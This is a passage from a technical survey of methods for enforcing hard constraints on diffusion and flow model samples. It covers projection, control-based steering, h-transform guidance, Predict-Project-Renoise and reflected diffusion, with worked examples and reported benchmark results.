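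The early correction may be stronger than this schedule suggests. In the example with total 10.4, V is the absolute violation, and any weight of at least 0.2 removes it completely, so the first-step weight of 2.7 already gives a full projection. If V were the squared violation, as in the main theorem of Narasimhan and colleagues, the same weight would leave a total of 10.03, and no finite weight would give exactly 10.

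The sampler adds no noise after the last correction. If the functions that define the rules are convex, the optimiser can find the exact minimum, and the finished series is valid to the solver's tolerance. For other rules, validity isn't guaranteed. The main theorem shows that every step is an ordinary reverse step with the prediction replaced by z, but it doesn't establish how the finished series are distributed over the valid set. On stock, traffic and air-quality data, Narasimhan and colleagues report that their series were 42% closer to real ones than those of the best earlier method, and about 10% better as training data for models tested on real series.

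### Rules checked through a decoder

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, add and remove noise in a latent, a table of numbers much smaller than the image. A separate network called the decoder turns the finished latent into an image. A rule such as "30% of the pixels are dark" can't be written directly in terms of the latent's numbers.

Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, decode the current latent at each sampling step and measure how far the image is from the valid set. They add a term for how far the image has moved, compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the latent by backpropagating through the decoder, and adjust the latent in small steps. The loop ends when the sum falls below a tolerance ε, so the violation is also below ε. If the nearest valid image is far away, the movement term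 can stay above ε, and the loop as written would never end.

Zampini and colleagues note that this correction isn't always a projection, because the valid image nearest to the current one may not come from the nearest valid latent. They prove convergence for convex valid sets when the latent space is smooth enough. The correction also acts on the current noisy latent, not on the predicted clean one, so it has the same difficulty with half-noisy states. A decoder normally trains on clean latents, so its output for a very noisy one may be a poor guide to the finished image.

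The method needs a gradient of the constraint, but in some of Zampini and colleagues' applications, a physics simulator checks the constraint and provides no gradient. They then use a heuristic or train a second network to imitate the simulator. An output that meets the tolerance according to this network may still fail in the real simulator, so they describe such constraints as soft.

### Which steps to correct

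Trupin and Xue (2026), in *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling*, look for a compromise between correcting every step and correcting only the finished sample. They limit the number of projections the sampler can use. After each update, they measure the defect, which is the distance from the proposed state to the valid set, and project only if it exceeds a threshold.

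The threshold depends on how many steps and projections are left. With 100 steps and 25 projections left, it is the 75th percentile of the defects that trial runs produced from that point on, so the sampler projects at roughly the quarter of the remaining steps with the largest defects. A moderate defect may go uncorrected early in the run but trigger a projection near the end, when there is less reason to save projections.

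The adaptive schedule was tested on PDM's path-planning sampler, with the network and projector unchanged. Projecting after every update led to less accumulated error along the sampling path than projecting once at the end. With a quarter of the projections, the adaptive schedule achieved 71.2% of that reduction, and evenly spaced corrections achieved 51.4%.

This measure shows how closely a schedule imitates PDM, not how closely its samples match the data. Because PDM also distorts the distribution, a schedule could match it exactly and still produce inaccurate samples. In simpler tests on known surfaces, the adaptive schedule always reduced the error along the path, but its effect on the endpoint varied. Compared with even spacing, it brought endpoints 78% closer to those of the fully projected sampler for rotations, but moved them 19% farther away for combined rotations and shifts.

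The amount of computation saved also depends on how easy the defect is to compute. A short formula gives the distance from a path to a circular obstacle. When there is no such formula, Trupin and Xue compute the defect by projecting the state, which takes as much computation as the projection they want to avoid. Their algorithm also reserves no projection for the last step, so a sampler that has used all its allowed projections can return an invalid output. Reserving one would solve this.

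### Steering the whole path

Several methods published since late 2025 treat sampling as a control problem. They add a push u to the learned velocity,

dx/dt = v(x, t) + u(x, t)

and look for a small push that makes the final x valid. Because the sampler applies the push gradually, it doesn't need to jump to the valid set. Finding the smallest possible push exactly would mean optimising all steps together, with many evaluations of the network for every sample, so each method takes a shortcut.

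*HardFlow* uses model predictive control, an engineering technique that plans ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. It enforces the rule at the end of the path and simplifies the planning problem to a single step. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) points out that HardFlow's guarantee holds only up to the error from this simplification. *MintFlow* (2026) instead computes the smallest change to an intermediate state that makes the unchanged flow end in the valid set. It finds this change from a linear approximation, so it may need to refine the change repeatedly when the rules are strongly nonlinear.

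*ConicFlow* (Khalafi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) plans over a short window of steps. It checks each rule on the predicted final sample, which it gets from a flow map, a network that jumps there from the end of the window. Each rule has a multiplier, a weight that rises while the predicted sample breaks the rule and falls when the sample satisfies it with room to spare. After each sampling step, the next window starts with the previous window's multipliers. The method needs gradients of the rule and, in this version, of the flow map.

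They prove that the final violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of multiplier updates per window. Reducing the violation tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many updates. The proof assumes that the velocity is a linear function of x plus a constant and that the rules are convex, assumptions that don't hold for image generators.

Khalafi and colleagues also tested ConicFlow on image editing with a large image generator. Another network scored each image for the requested change, and the edited image had to reach a target of 1.1 to 1.5 times the unedited image's score. ConicFlow met the target in nearly 100% of cases. As the target rose, HardFlow met it less often and its images developed visible noise. ConicFlow also needed up to 20 times less control energy than HardFlow, measured as the total squared size of the push.

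Kurtz and Davydov avoid planning altogether. Their Lagrangian dual flows add one extra equation for each rule g(x) = 0 and solve everything together:

dx/dt = v(x, t) − Jᵀλ − c·Jᵀg(x)

dλ/dt = g(x) / (1 − t)²

Here J contains the derivatives of g, and c is a constant. The last term of the first equation is an ordinary penalty. On its own it leaves some violation, because the learned velocity pushes the sample away from the valid set and the two balance before the violation reaches zero. The multiplier λ accumulates the violation over time, so its push grows as long as the violation lasts. The factor 1/(1 − t)², which rises from 4 at t = 0.5 to 100 at t = 0.9, makes it grow faster towards the end. Each evaluation needs only one gradient of the rules and no inner solver.

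Kurtz and Davydov prove that the violation falls to zero as t approaches 1, at a rate given by a power of 1 − t. The proof requires the equations to stay independent of one another, the path to stay bounded, and J Jᵀ to stay close to a fixed matrix. The last condition always holds for linear rules. For inequalities, they prove the result for one version of the method but test a simplified one. They make no claim about the distribution of the samples.

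In seven tests with 20 samples each, the average violation was between 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻². Two Gauss–Newton corrections at the end brought it below 10⁻⁷ in six of the tests and to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ in the other, a path around six obstacles. PCFM also gets its tight tolerance from final corrections. Including these corrections, the method took 8.4 milliseconds per sample on the circle, compared with 42.9 for PCFM, and 186 milliseconds compared with 225 on completing half-erased handwritten digits.

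A barrier function is positive inside the valid set and negative outside it. Control engineers use such functions to keep robots out of dangerous states, but a generative model starts from noise, which is almost certainly invalid. Some earlier methods therefore force the sample into the valid set by a deadline, which can require abrupt pushes. Kurtz and Davydov tested a barrier method that solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It took 2.4 seconds to produce a path around two obstacles, compared with 0.05 seconds for their own method, and some of its runs failed numerically.

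Gadginmath and colleagues start with a loose version of the rule, which the starting noise already satisfies, and tighten it step by step. Suppose the four cells must total at least 10 and the starting noise totals 0.8. The barrier function is the total minus 10, so it starts at −9.2, and the sampler initially allows a shortfall of 9.2. If this allowance shrinks evenly, the total must be at least 5.4 halfway through and 10 at the end. At each step, the sampler draws the random noise first, then finds the smallest push that keeps the next state within the current allowance. Finding this push is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem, which here has an explicit solution.

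They prove that the final sample is valid for every draw of the noise, even if the valid set is not convex. The proof covers the discrete steps that a computer takes, not just an idealised continuous path, but it assumes that a suitable correction exists at every state. In their tests on physical simulations, images and robot movements, every sample was valid.

The schedule also affects how far the samples drift from the model's own distribution. Gadginmath and colleagues argue that corrections do the least harm at high noise, before the details of the sample are settled, and that their shrinking allowance concentrates corrections there. They bound the difference between the corrected and original distributions by a sum with one term per step. Using the smallest push at each step minimises that step's term but doesn't guarantee the smallest sum, because a slightly larger push early on could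 avoid a much larger one later.

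## Which distribution a projected sampler draws from

In the example of a standard normal distribution under the rule x ≥ 1, a sampler that projects once at the end puts 84% of its outputs exactly at 1. The constrained distribution has no such spike. The projected outputs have a mean of 1.08 instead of 1.53, and 2.3% of them are above 2 instead of about 14%. The feasibility rate is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the difference.

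Projecting after many small steps shrinks the spike. When a projected Langevin sampler for this target adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each update, about 10% of its samples are exactly 1. That share falls roughly in proportion to the standard deviation, to about 1% at 0.01. PDM's last updates are that small, but its earlier updates, at high noise, cause a different kind of error.

### The term that projection leaves out

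To draw from the constrained distribution, a diffusion sampler should follow the score of noisy versions of valid examples only. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe derive this score from Bayes' rule. If only valid examples x₀ enter the forward process, the density of the noisy state xₜ is proportional to the integral of p(xₜ | x₀)·p(x₀) over the valid set. This product equals p(x₀ | xₜ)·pₜ(xₜ), where pₜ is the ordinary density of noisy data. Since pₜ(xₜ) doesn't depend on x₀, it moves outside the integral:

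constrained density of xₜ ∝ pₜ(xₜ) · P(x₀ is valid | xₜ)

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

constrained score = score(xₜ) + ∇ log P(x₀ is valid | xₜ)

The added term, here called the validity gradient, points towards noisy states that are more likely to end as valid outputs.

In the normal example, every quantity has an exact formula. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the clean value given xₜ is normal with mean xₜ/2 and standard deviation 0.71.

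| Noisy state xₜ | Chance that x₀ ≥ 1 | Ordinary score | Validity gradient | Constrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 50% | −1 | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 92% | −2 | 0.11 | −1.89 |

PDM uses only the ordinary score and omits the validity gradient. At xₜ = 2 the state is already valid, so the projection does nothing, and the ordinary score pulls the state towards the boundary more than twice as strongly as the correct score would. PDM also keeps every noisy state at or above 1, although 32% of correctly noised valid examples lie below 1. Correcting the predicted clean sample instead, as ECI and PCFM do, allows noisy states below 1 but also omits the validity gradient. At xₜ = 0 the denoiser predicts 0 and the projection moves this to 1, but the valid clean values that could have produced xₜ average 1.32. Masking invalid tokens in a text model omits the same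 kind of term, and graph repair introduces a different bias.

As the noise falls, the validity gradient shrinks towards zero everywhere except in a thin layer near the boundary, where projection has a similar effect. PDM's last updates therefore target nearly the right distribution, but they are too small to undo earlier errors. With noise of 0.01, 100 updates typically move a sample by only about 0.1.

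### Where projection alone is enough

Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for a log-concave density on a convex set, projection alone can reach the constrained distribution if the sampler keeps the same target throughout and makes enough small updates. As the updates shrink, the sampler approaches reflected Brownian motion, a continuous random path that bounces off the boundary. Their proof compares two such paths that start at different points and receive mirrored noise until they meet, after which they move together. Because the set is convex and the density has a single peak, neither the reflections nor the pull of the score can push the paths apart. The noise eventually brings them together, so the distribution of samples stops depending on where the sampler started.

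Bubeck and colleagues also explain that the samples stay spread out because the variance of the sampler's noise equals the step size. Projected stochastic gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, uses the same kind of update but converges to the single most likely point if its noise variance shrinks faster than the step size.

Their bound on the number of updates also grows quickly as the required accuracy increases. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 2⁸ = 256 for the uniform distribution and by 2¹² = 4,096 for other densities. The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions.

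Generative models usually violate several of the theorem's conditions. Their densities have many peaks, and a chain of small steps can take an extremely long time to move between them. The score is learned rather than exact, and the valid set may not be convex. The theorem also requires the valid set to contain a small ball, so it doesn't directly cover equality constraints.

### When the valid set has zero volume

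If the constraint is an equation, P(valid) is usually zero and the formula for the constrained distribution becomes 0/0. A natural remedy is to allow a small error in the equation and shrink it to zero, but the limiting distribution depends on how that error is measured.

Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, illustrate this with two independent standard normal numbers X₁ and X₂ and the rule X₁ = X₂. Keeping only pairs whose difference is close to 0 gives X₁ a density proportional to exp(−x²) as the tolerance shrinks to 0, with a peak at x = 0. Keeping only pairs whose ratio is close to 1 gives a density proportional to |x|·exp(−x²) in the same limit, which is zero at x = 0. The average of X₁² is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, although both methods impose the same equation on the same model.

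The disagreement comes from the shape of the accepted region. Pairs with a difference of at most 0.01 form a strip of constant width around the line X₁ = X₂, but pairs with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.01 form a wedge that narrows to a point at the origin, so few pairs near zero qualify. In general, if the rule is written as q(x) = 0 and samples with |q(x)| ≤ δ are accepted, the width of the strip at each point is about 2δ divided by the length of q's gradient there. As δ goes to zero, the resulting distribution therefore gives more weight to places where q changes slowly. This effect disappears for a rule such as a fixed total, because the gradient of the sum is the same everywhere.

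*Monte Carlo on manifolds in high dimensions* (Xu and Holmes-Cerfon, 2023) describes the same choice in physics. If a very stiff spring holds two particles at a fixed distance, the limiting distribution includes a factor of one over the length of the constraint's gradient. If the distance is fixed by definition, the distribution is the model's density restricted to the surface, without that factor. *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012) derives such conditional densities in general using the co-area formula, which relates volumes to areas on a surface.

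Two recent papers describe what a user must specify to remove the ambiguity. According to *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026), the ambiguity appears only if the condition does not refer to a random variable, so someone who has measured the difference and found 0 has no ambiguity to resolve. Trésor and Lukashchuk ask the user to state how distance is measured in the model, and they define the conditional density as a limit that uses this distance. For smooth surfaces with ordinary distance, the limit is the density restricted to the surface.

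The choice also affects how researchers evaluate constrained samplers. In their two-dimensional tests, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe draw a random smooth function f, require f(x) = 0, and measure the violation as c(x) = 1 − exp(−f(x)²). Their reference uses rejection sampling and accepts points with c(x) ≤ 0.01, which means |f(x)| is at most about 0.1. This band around the curve is wider where f changes slowly, so the reference gives those stretches extra weight. A sampler that drew perfectly from the model's density restricted to the curve would therefore not match the reference exactly.

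Even after this choice, projecting random steps does not sample the surface exactly. Xu and Holmes-Cerfon use a method that does, provided the density is known up to a constant factor. It takes a random step along the surface's tangent, projects back onto the surface, and uses the probability of the reverse move to help decide whether to accept the step. If the solver fails or can't retrace the step, the sampler stays where it was. PDM instead adds noise in all directions before projecting. Xu and Holmes-Cerfon explain that such a move can't go through the same test without extra work, because many noise values lead to the same projected point and the probability of the move is therefore unknown. Their test also needs the ratio of the densities at the two points, and a diffusion network supplies only the gradient of the log density.

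### Predict-Project-Renoise

Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR), the sampler that Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe propose, approximates a procedure that would draw from the constrained distribution without computing the validity gradient. At a fixed noise level, the ideal procedure repeats two operations:

1. Consider all valid clean outputs that could have produced the current noisy state, and draw one according to its probability.
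2. Add fresh noise to it to obtain a new noisy state.

If the current state is a correctly noised valid example, the new clean output also follows the constrained distribution, and noising it gives another correctly noised valid example. The procedure therefore leaves the constrained distribution at this noise level unchanged, which makes it a stationary distribution. Because Gaussian noise can move the state anywhere, this is the only stationary distribution, and repeating the procedure converges to it from any start. The proof assumes that the model gives the valid set a positive probability. The constraints in the main tests are equations, so the proof applies only if the valid set is widened by a tolerance.

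Drawing from the valid clean outputs is as hard as the original problem. PPR replaces the draw by a single estimate:

1. Take an ordinary sampling step to the next lower noise level.
2. Adjust the noisy state x with an optimiser until the violation of its predicted clean sample, c(denoiser(x)), is as small as possible.
3. Take the predicted clean sample of the adjusted state and add fresh noise to it.
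4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of M times, then continue with step 1.

Step 2 doesn't penalise the distance moved, so it isn't strictly a projection. It still tends to stay near the current state, because the optimiser starts there and makes at most eight iterations. The optimiser needs the gradient of the violation, so it can't handle graphs, text or rules that only a pass-or-fail program can check.

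Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe bound the resulting error at one noise level by

(a·L)^M · D + Δ / (1 − a·L)

Here a is the factor by which the forward process scales the data, and L is the largest factor by which steps 2 and 3 can stretch the difference between two noisy states before the new noise is added. D is the distance between the starting distribution and the one PPR converges to, and Δ is the largest error that the single estimate causes in one repetition. Repetition reduces the mixing error, (a·L)^M · D, as long as a·L is below 1, but it does not remove the bias, Δ/(1 − a·L), which comes from using one estimate instead of a random draw.

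Both parts of the bound depend strongly on the noise level. For standard normal data with no constraint, a·L is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.5 at σ = 1 and 0.99 at σ = 0.1. Ten repetitions reduce the mixing error to 0.1% of its initial value at σ = 1, but only to about 90% at σ = 0.1.

In the same example, the bias reduces spread because the sampler uses the denoiser's output, which is an average, in place of a random draw. If the sampler keeps denoising and renoising at a low noise level, the clean values settle at a variance of about 0.5, while the data have a variance of 1. The bias is small when only one valid output is plausible given the noisy state, because the average is then close to that output.

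### Tests of Predict-Project-Renoise

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe tested each part of PPR by removing it. Without renoising, the sampler diverged on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and failed badly on the two-dimensional problems. They also tried correcting the predicted clean sample directly instead of changing the noisy state through the denoiser. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, this produced no valid samples, and the samples contained sudden jumps that real solutions don't have. The denoiser prevents such jumps because it has learned how neighbouring values go together, so a change the constraint requires at one point spreads to the others. More repetitions kept improving the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky samples, but the two-dimensional results barely changed after the first few.

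The two-dimensional tests used two data distributions, a checkerboard and a curved mixture of Gaussians, with twelve random rules each. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe pooled the generated and reference samples, linked every point to its nearest neighbours and calculated the share of links that joined a generated sample to a reference sample. This share is 0.5 when the distributions match and 0 when they are completely separate.

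In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, samples had to match the sine of the solution at the first, middle and last of 128 time points, which loses some information because different values can have the same sine. The system is deterministic, so Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe expected samples to agree closely with the solution that supplied these sines, and they measured the average error against it. PPR's single estimate also suits a problem with one plausible answer.

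The comparison included PDM and Constrained Posterior Sampling, the time-series method of Narasimhan and colleagues. It also included hard data consistency, which optimises the predicted clean sample and adds noise again, and trust sampling, which limits how far the optimiser may move. DiffusionPDE guides the sampler with gradients from the observations and the equation.

| Method | 2D, valid | 2D, match (0.5 is best) | 2D, seconds | Equation, valid | Equation, error | Equation, seconds |
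|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 79.0% | 0.375 | 14.9 | 82.7% | 0.503 | 80.2 |
| PDM | 1.4% | 0.002 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 1.137 | 296 |
| Constrained Posterior Sampling | 31.6% | 0.373 | 5.9 | 0.0% | 1.179 | 50.8 |
| Hard data consistency | 30.3% | 0.375 | 3.5 | 0.0% | 1.152 | 49.8 |
| Trust sampling | 0.1% | 0.124 | 3.8 | 0.0% | 0.614 | 398 |
| DiffusionPDE | – | – | – | 8.2% | 1.035 | 91.5 |

On the two-dimensional problems, PPR had a higher feasibility rate than hard data consistency and Constrained Posterior Sampling, but both matched the reference distribution as well as PPR did. If a user discards invalid samples, hard data consistency needs about 40% less time than PPR to produce the same number of valid ones. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, PPR was much better on both feasibility and match to the reference distribution. DiffusionPDE, the next best method by feasibility, needs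 more than eleven times as long as PPR per valid sample.

PPR itself doesn't guarantee validity, and its rates were 79.0% and 82.7%. Its optimiser stops after a fixed number of iterations, even if the violation is still above the tolerance. In a separate test on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, raising the number of iterations from 2 to 32 increased the feasibility rate from 33.3% to 95.9% and the running time from 39 to 305 seconds. In two dimensions, the rate stayed near 78% from eight iterations onwards.

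PDM's 1.4% is far below the perfect scores that Christopher and colleagues reported in 2024. Their tasks had reliable projectors, such as sorting pixels or redrawing an object. The curves f(x) = 0 and the sine rule have no such projection formula, and the tolerances were tight. When Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe included easier rules in the average for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, PDM's feasibility rate was 56.9%.

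Another of their tests suggests that the projector in their version of PDM was also weak. The test required the solution's spatial mean to be zero at every time, and subtracting the mean projects exactly onto the set of valid solutions. A sampler that ended with this subtraction would produce samples that were valid up to rounding error, but PDM scored 0%. PPR scored 100%, but Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe set the tolerance to the largest violation among PPR's own samples, so that score is not very informative. The comparison therefore shows how PDM performs with a general-purpose solver. An exact projector would change PDM's feasibility rate but would not remove the distortion of the distribution.

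The largest test used Appa, a latent diffusion model of the global atmosphere. Each state of the atmosphere has about 74 million values. The constraint required the decoded weather at noon to match a real observation, and the model filled in the other hours of the day. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe generated 32 samples for each of four dates and compared their average with the actual weather. For air temperature near the ground, PPR's error was 1.40 K. MMPS, a method for conditioning on noisy observations, came closest at 1.54 K, and the other methods' errors were between 3.0 and 4.9 K. PPR and MMPS each took about two hours to generate 32 samples.

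PPR's weather samples were too similar to one another. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, the ratio of the samples' spread to the error of their average is about 1. For temperature, it was 0.59 with PPR and 0.75 with MMPS. PPR loses spread by using a single estimate, which may explain part of the shortfall, though the underlying weather model could contribute too.

### Learning the chance of ending valid

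A sampler can use the validity gradient itself instead of approximating the draw from the valid outputs. The function h(x, t) gives the probability that the sampler will finish at a valid output if it is in state x at time t. Adding g(t)²·∇ log h(x, t) to the sampler's drift, where g(t) is the strength of its noise, conditions the unconstrained process on a valid ending. This is Doob's h-transform, which Joseph Doob published in 1957. *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding* (2023) applied it to diffusion models with equality constraints.

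Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) prove in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* that, with the exact h, the finished sample follows the constrained distribution of the pretrained model and is valid with probability one. This result also requires the starting noise to be conditioned on the final sample being valid, but in practice they start from ordinary noise. The difference is small if the forward process has destroyed nearly all information about the data.

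Nobody can calculate h exactly for a neural network, so Guo and colleagues learn it. They run the pretrained model many times, label each run 1 if its output is valid and 0 otherwise, and train a second network to predict the label from the intermediate states. If this second network minimises the squared error, its prediction is h.

Even when h is accurate, its gradient may not be, and dividing by h magnifies the error where h is small. Guo and colleagues therefore train a third network for the gradient alone. Over a short time δ, the change in h times the change in x, divided by g²δ, equals the gradient of h on average, so the network can be trained on this quantity without differentiating h.

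One of their tests shifts and rescales the normal example to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, under the rule x > 3. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the generated samples and the constrained distribution. It was 0.069 with one extra network and 0.044 with the separate gradient network. A single projection at the end would give 0.84. With a two-dimensional normal distribution, the separate gradient network reduced the distance to the correct distribution from 0.345 to 0.077.

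The method worked less well on real data. Guo and colleagues trained a model on the daily returns of four US stocks and asked for scenarios in which Tesla's cumulative log return over the last ten days was below −5%. In the unmodified model's runs that met this condition, an equally weighted portfolio of the four stocks had an average log return of −2.2% over the last five days. At a guidance strength of 1, which the theory prescribes, the two versions of the method gave −0.01% and −0.36%, so the learned correction was far too weak. Raising the strength to 5 gave −1.3% for the version with one network and −3.4% for the one with a separate gradient network. The theorem doesn't apply at strengths other than 1, so the user has to tune the strength for each problem.

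The method is harder to use when valid outputs are rare. If one run in a million is valid, a hundred thousand labelled runs will probably contain no valid example, and h can't be learned from them. Guo and colleagues bound the constrained distribution's error in total variation distance by the pretrained model's error times 3/(2ρ), where ρ is the probability of a valid output under the data. With ρ = 0.01 the factor is 150, so an error of 0.1% in the pretrained model can become an error of up to 15%. If the constraint is an equation whose solutions have zero volume, ρ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. A second bound, on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, doesn't grow in this way, but it requires strongly log-concave data.

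Labelling complete runs of the model takes a lot of computation. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) reports that a related method needed five million network evaluations to obtain 5,000 independent outcomes. Jaiswal and Farooque instead check existing examples, add noise to them, and train a small network to predict the label from the noisy version. The network learns the probability of validity under the data, which differs from the probability under the model if the model is inaccurate. When they shortened sampling from 1,000 steps to 100, the share of unguided images that met one of their rules rose from 31.5% to 46.0%, and the network's predictions became clearly less accurate, but 99.5% of guided images still met the rule.

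Jaiswal and Farooque compared guidance with rejection sampling on small colour images. For two rules that 30.8% and 22.5% of unguided images met, guidance at strength 2 raised the rates to 97.2% and 99.5%, with FID scores close to those of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling took 3.0 and 4.2 times as long per valid image. For a rule that 1.7% of unguided images met, rejection sampling needs about 59 draws per valid image and took 53 to 55 times as long as guidance. These comparisons exclude the training of the extra network for each rule.

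The size of the validity gradient matters as well as its direction. In the normal example, the size is 1.32 for a noisy state that is unlikely to end valid and 0.11 for one that almost certainly will. Some guidance methods rescale the gradient to the same size for every sample. When Jaiswal and Farooque did this while keeping the average size unchanged, the share of valid images fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points.

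Stronger guidance can also reduce variety. When small molecules had to meet a rule about weight and chemical bonding, the share that did rose from 54.3% without guidance to 88.7% at strength 2 and 99.5% at strength 50. The share of distinct molecules fell from 98.0% without guidance to 92.4% and 63.2% at the same strengths. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a rule that images must be nearly grey, guidance raised the share that met the rule from 7.2% to only 60.0%. At 60%, discarding the failures takes fewer than two draws per valid image on average.

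Methods based on h can't impose a rule that the model's samples never satisfy, such as the Moon's gravity in the falling-object videos. In that case h is zero everywhere, so its logarithm has no gradient, and there is no constrained distribution to draw from. PDM can still return valid videos, but no target distribution defines how often each one should appear.

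## Building the constraint into the noise process or the training

When a sampler corrects its own states, the network receives inputs unlike its training inputs. Many image diffusion models have long had this problem because they clip every pixel to the range 0 to 255 after each step. To avoid it, some researchers change the noise process so that noised training examples stay in the valid set, and others run the correction during training. Both approaches require training or fine-tuning a network, but PDM does not.

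### Clipping and its side effects

Clipping stops small errors from growing. Lou and Ermon (2023) explain in *Reflected Diffusion Models* that the network's errors push a sample into regions where the network had little training data. Its estimates are worse there, so the error grows at the next step. They tested this on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs with classifier-free guidance, which makes images match their labels more closely by exaggerating the difference between the network's scores with and without the label. Without clipping, about half of the samples diverged and came out blank, even at a low guidance weight of 1.

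The network learns from examples with ordinary Gaussian noise, which often takes pixels far outside their valid range, while the sampler keeps clipping them back into it. Lou and Ermon suspect that this mismatch is why clipped samplers produce oversaturated images at high guidance weights. Dynamic clipping, a common variant, first divides all pixels by a high percentile of their absolute values, but it did no better in their tests. Clipping also rules out the deterministic version of the sampler, because the clipped process no longer matches the one the network learned to reverse.

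### Reflected diffusion

Lou and Ermon's alternative is reflected diffusion, in which the noise itself never leaves the valid set. Its forward process is

dx = f(x, t)·dt + g(t)·dB + dL

The drift f and the random noise g·dB are the same as in an ordinary diffusion. The boundary term dL is zero inside the set, and when x reaches the boundary, it cancels the outward part of the movement. A computer can simulate this by drawing ordinary noise and reflecting any overshoot back into the set. For a pixel scaled to the range 0 to 1, a move from 0.9 to 1.2 ends at 0.8, whereas clipping would leave it at 1.

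Since nothing crosses the boundary, the density pₜ of the noisy states satisfies a no-flux condition at every boundary point:

(pₜ·f − ½g²·∇pₜ)·n = 0

Here n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The drift and the noise together carry no probability out of the set. Lou and Ermon use no drift, so the density spreads out until it is uniform, like heat in a closed container.

Sampling starts from a uniformly random point of the set and follows the reversed process

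dx = (f − g²·score)·dt + g·dB + dL

with time running backwards. This is the usual reverse process plus a boundary term. Each step folds back any overshoot, so the output is valid even if the network has learned badly. The noisy training examples stayed inside the set too, so the score the network learns is the right one for this sampler, with no validity gradient missing. (Graph models have a counterpart: noise that only deletes edges can never create a cycle.)

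Training is harder than for an ordinary diffusion model. Implicit score matching, a standard method, uses integration by parts to remove the unknown score from the loss. On a bounded set, this leaves an integral over the boundary that takes too much computation to evaluate. To remove this integral, earlier researchers multiplied the loss by a function that vanishes at the boundary, but this also reduces the weight of nearby points, which make up almost the entire set in high dimensions. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and 99.8% of the volume of the corresponding unit cube lies within 0.001 of a face.

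Lou and Ermon instead use denoising score matching, where the network's target is the gradient of the log probability that noise takes the clean example x₀ to x. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the target is (x₀ − x)/σ². In the reflected process, x₀ can reach x directly or after one or more bounces, and the density sums over all these routes. Suppose x₀ = 0.9 and σ = 0.3. At x = 0.8, the Gaussian target is 1.11 and the reflected one is 1.98. At x = 1, the Gaussian target is −1.11 and the reflected one is 0, because the contributions from the direct route and the bounce off the boundary cancel. A network trained on ordinary noise therefore gives a clipped sampler the wrong gradient near the boundary.

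Lou and Ermon use the sum over bounces when the noise is small and a series of cosines when it is large, so they need only about five terms at any noise level. On a cube, each pixel bounces independently of the others, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and training takes about as long as for an ordinary model. For other sets, they suggest smoothly mapping the set's interior to a cube.

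Lou and Ermon also prove that, as the steps shrink, a clipped sampler converges to the reflected process with the same drift, provided that the drift is smooth enough. Image models that clip have therefore been approximately simulating a reflected process, but with a score trained for an unreflected one. With finite steps, they got better samples by folding the overshoot back than by clipping it.

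The deterministic flow for a reflected process has no boundary term, because the no-flux condition removes the flow's outward component at the boundary. *Reflected diffusion, no-flux continuity equations and confined Lagrangian flows in bounded domains* (2026) calls this somewhat surprising, since the flow's density obeys a simpler kind of equation than the reflected process does, but says the two densities should agree if both equations have unique solutions. A learned score meets the no-flux condition only approximately, so a numerical solver can still step outside the valid set. Lou and Ermon used this flow, which also gives the model's likelihood, to generate guided images in about 100 network evaluations instead of 1,000.

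Reflected diffusion was competitive in 2023 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. Its Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, was 10.46, the highest then reported for models that generate images without labels. Its FID of 2.72 was worse than the 1.97 of the best model in Lou and Ermon's comparison. They attribute the gap to leftover noise of one or two pixel levels. An ordinary diffusion model can remove this noise with a formula based on the score function, but the formula fails for reflected noise, so they trained a separate denoising network. Each image took 1,000 sampling steps, each with an additional Langevin correction.

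### Barriers, rejection and mirror maps

*Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (Fishman, Klarner and colleagues, 2023) studies a broader class of valid sets than cubes: those defined by inequalities, such as polytopes (shapes with flat faces). It compares two noise processes that stay inside these sets.

Their log-barrier process shrinks the noise near the boundary. For the interval from 0 to 1, the barrier function is −log x − log(1 − x), which grows without limit at both ends. Its second derivative is 1/x² + 1/(1 − x)², and the process divides the noise by the square root of this number. The noise is 0.35 times its normal size at x = 0.5 and 0.01 times at x = 0.01, where the factor is about equal to the distance to the boundary. The exact process never touches the boundary, but a computer's finite steps can overshoot it, so the practical algorithm still includes a projection. In several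 dimensions, the second derivative becomes a matrix, and each step needs its inverse square root.

The reflected random walk of Fishman and colleagues leaves the noise unchanged. Each step moves in a straight line to the first boundary face in its path, bounces off and continues until it has covered its full length. The method needs the distance to every face, which is easy to compute for polytopes and balls. They designed their approach to cover non-convex polytopes too, although their derivation assumes a convex set.

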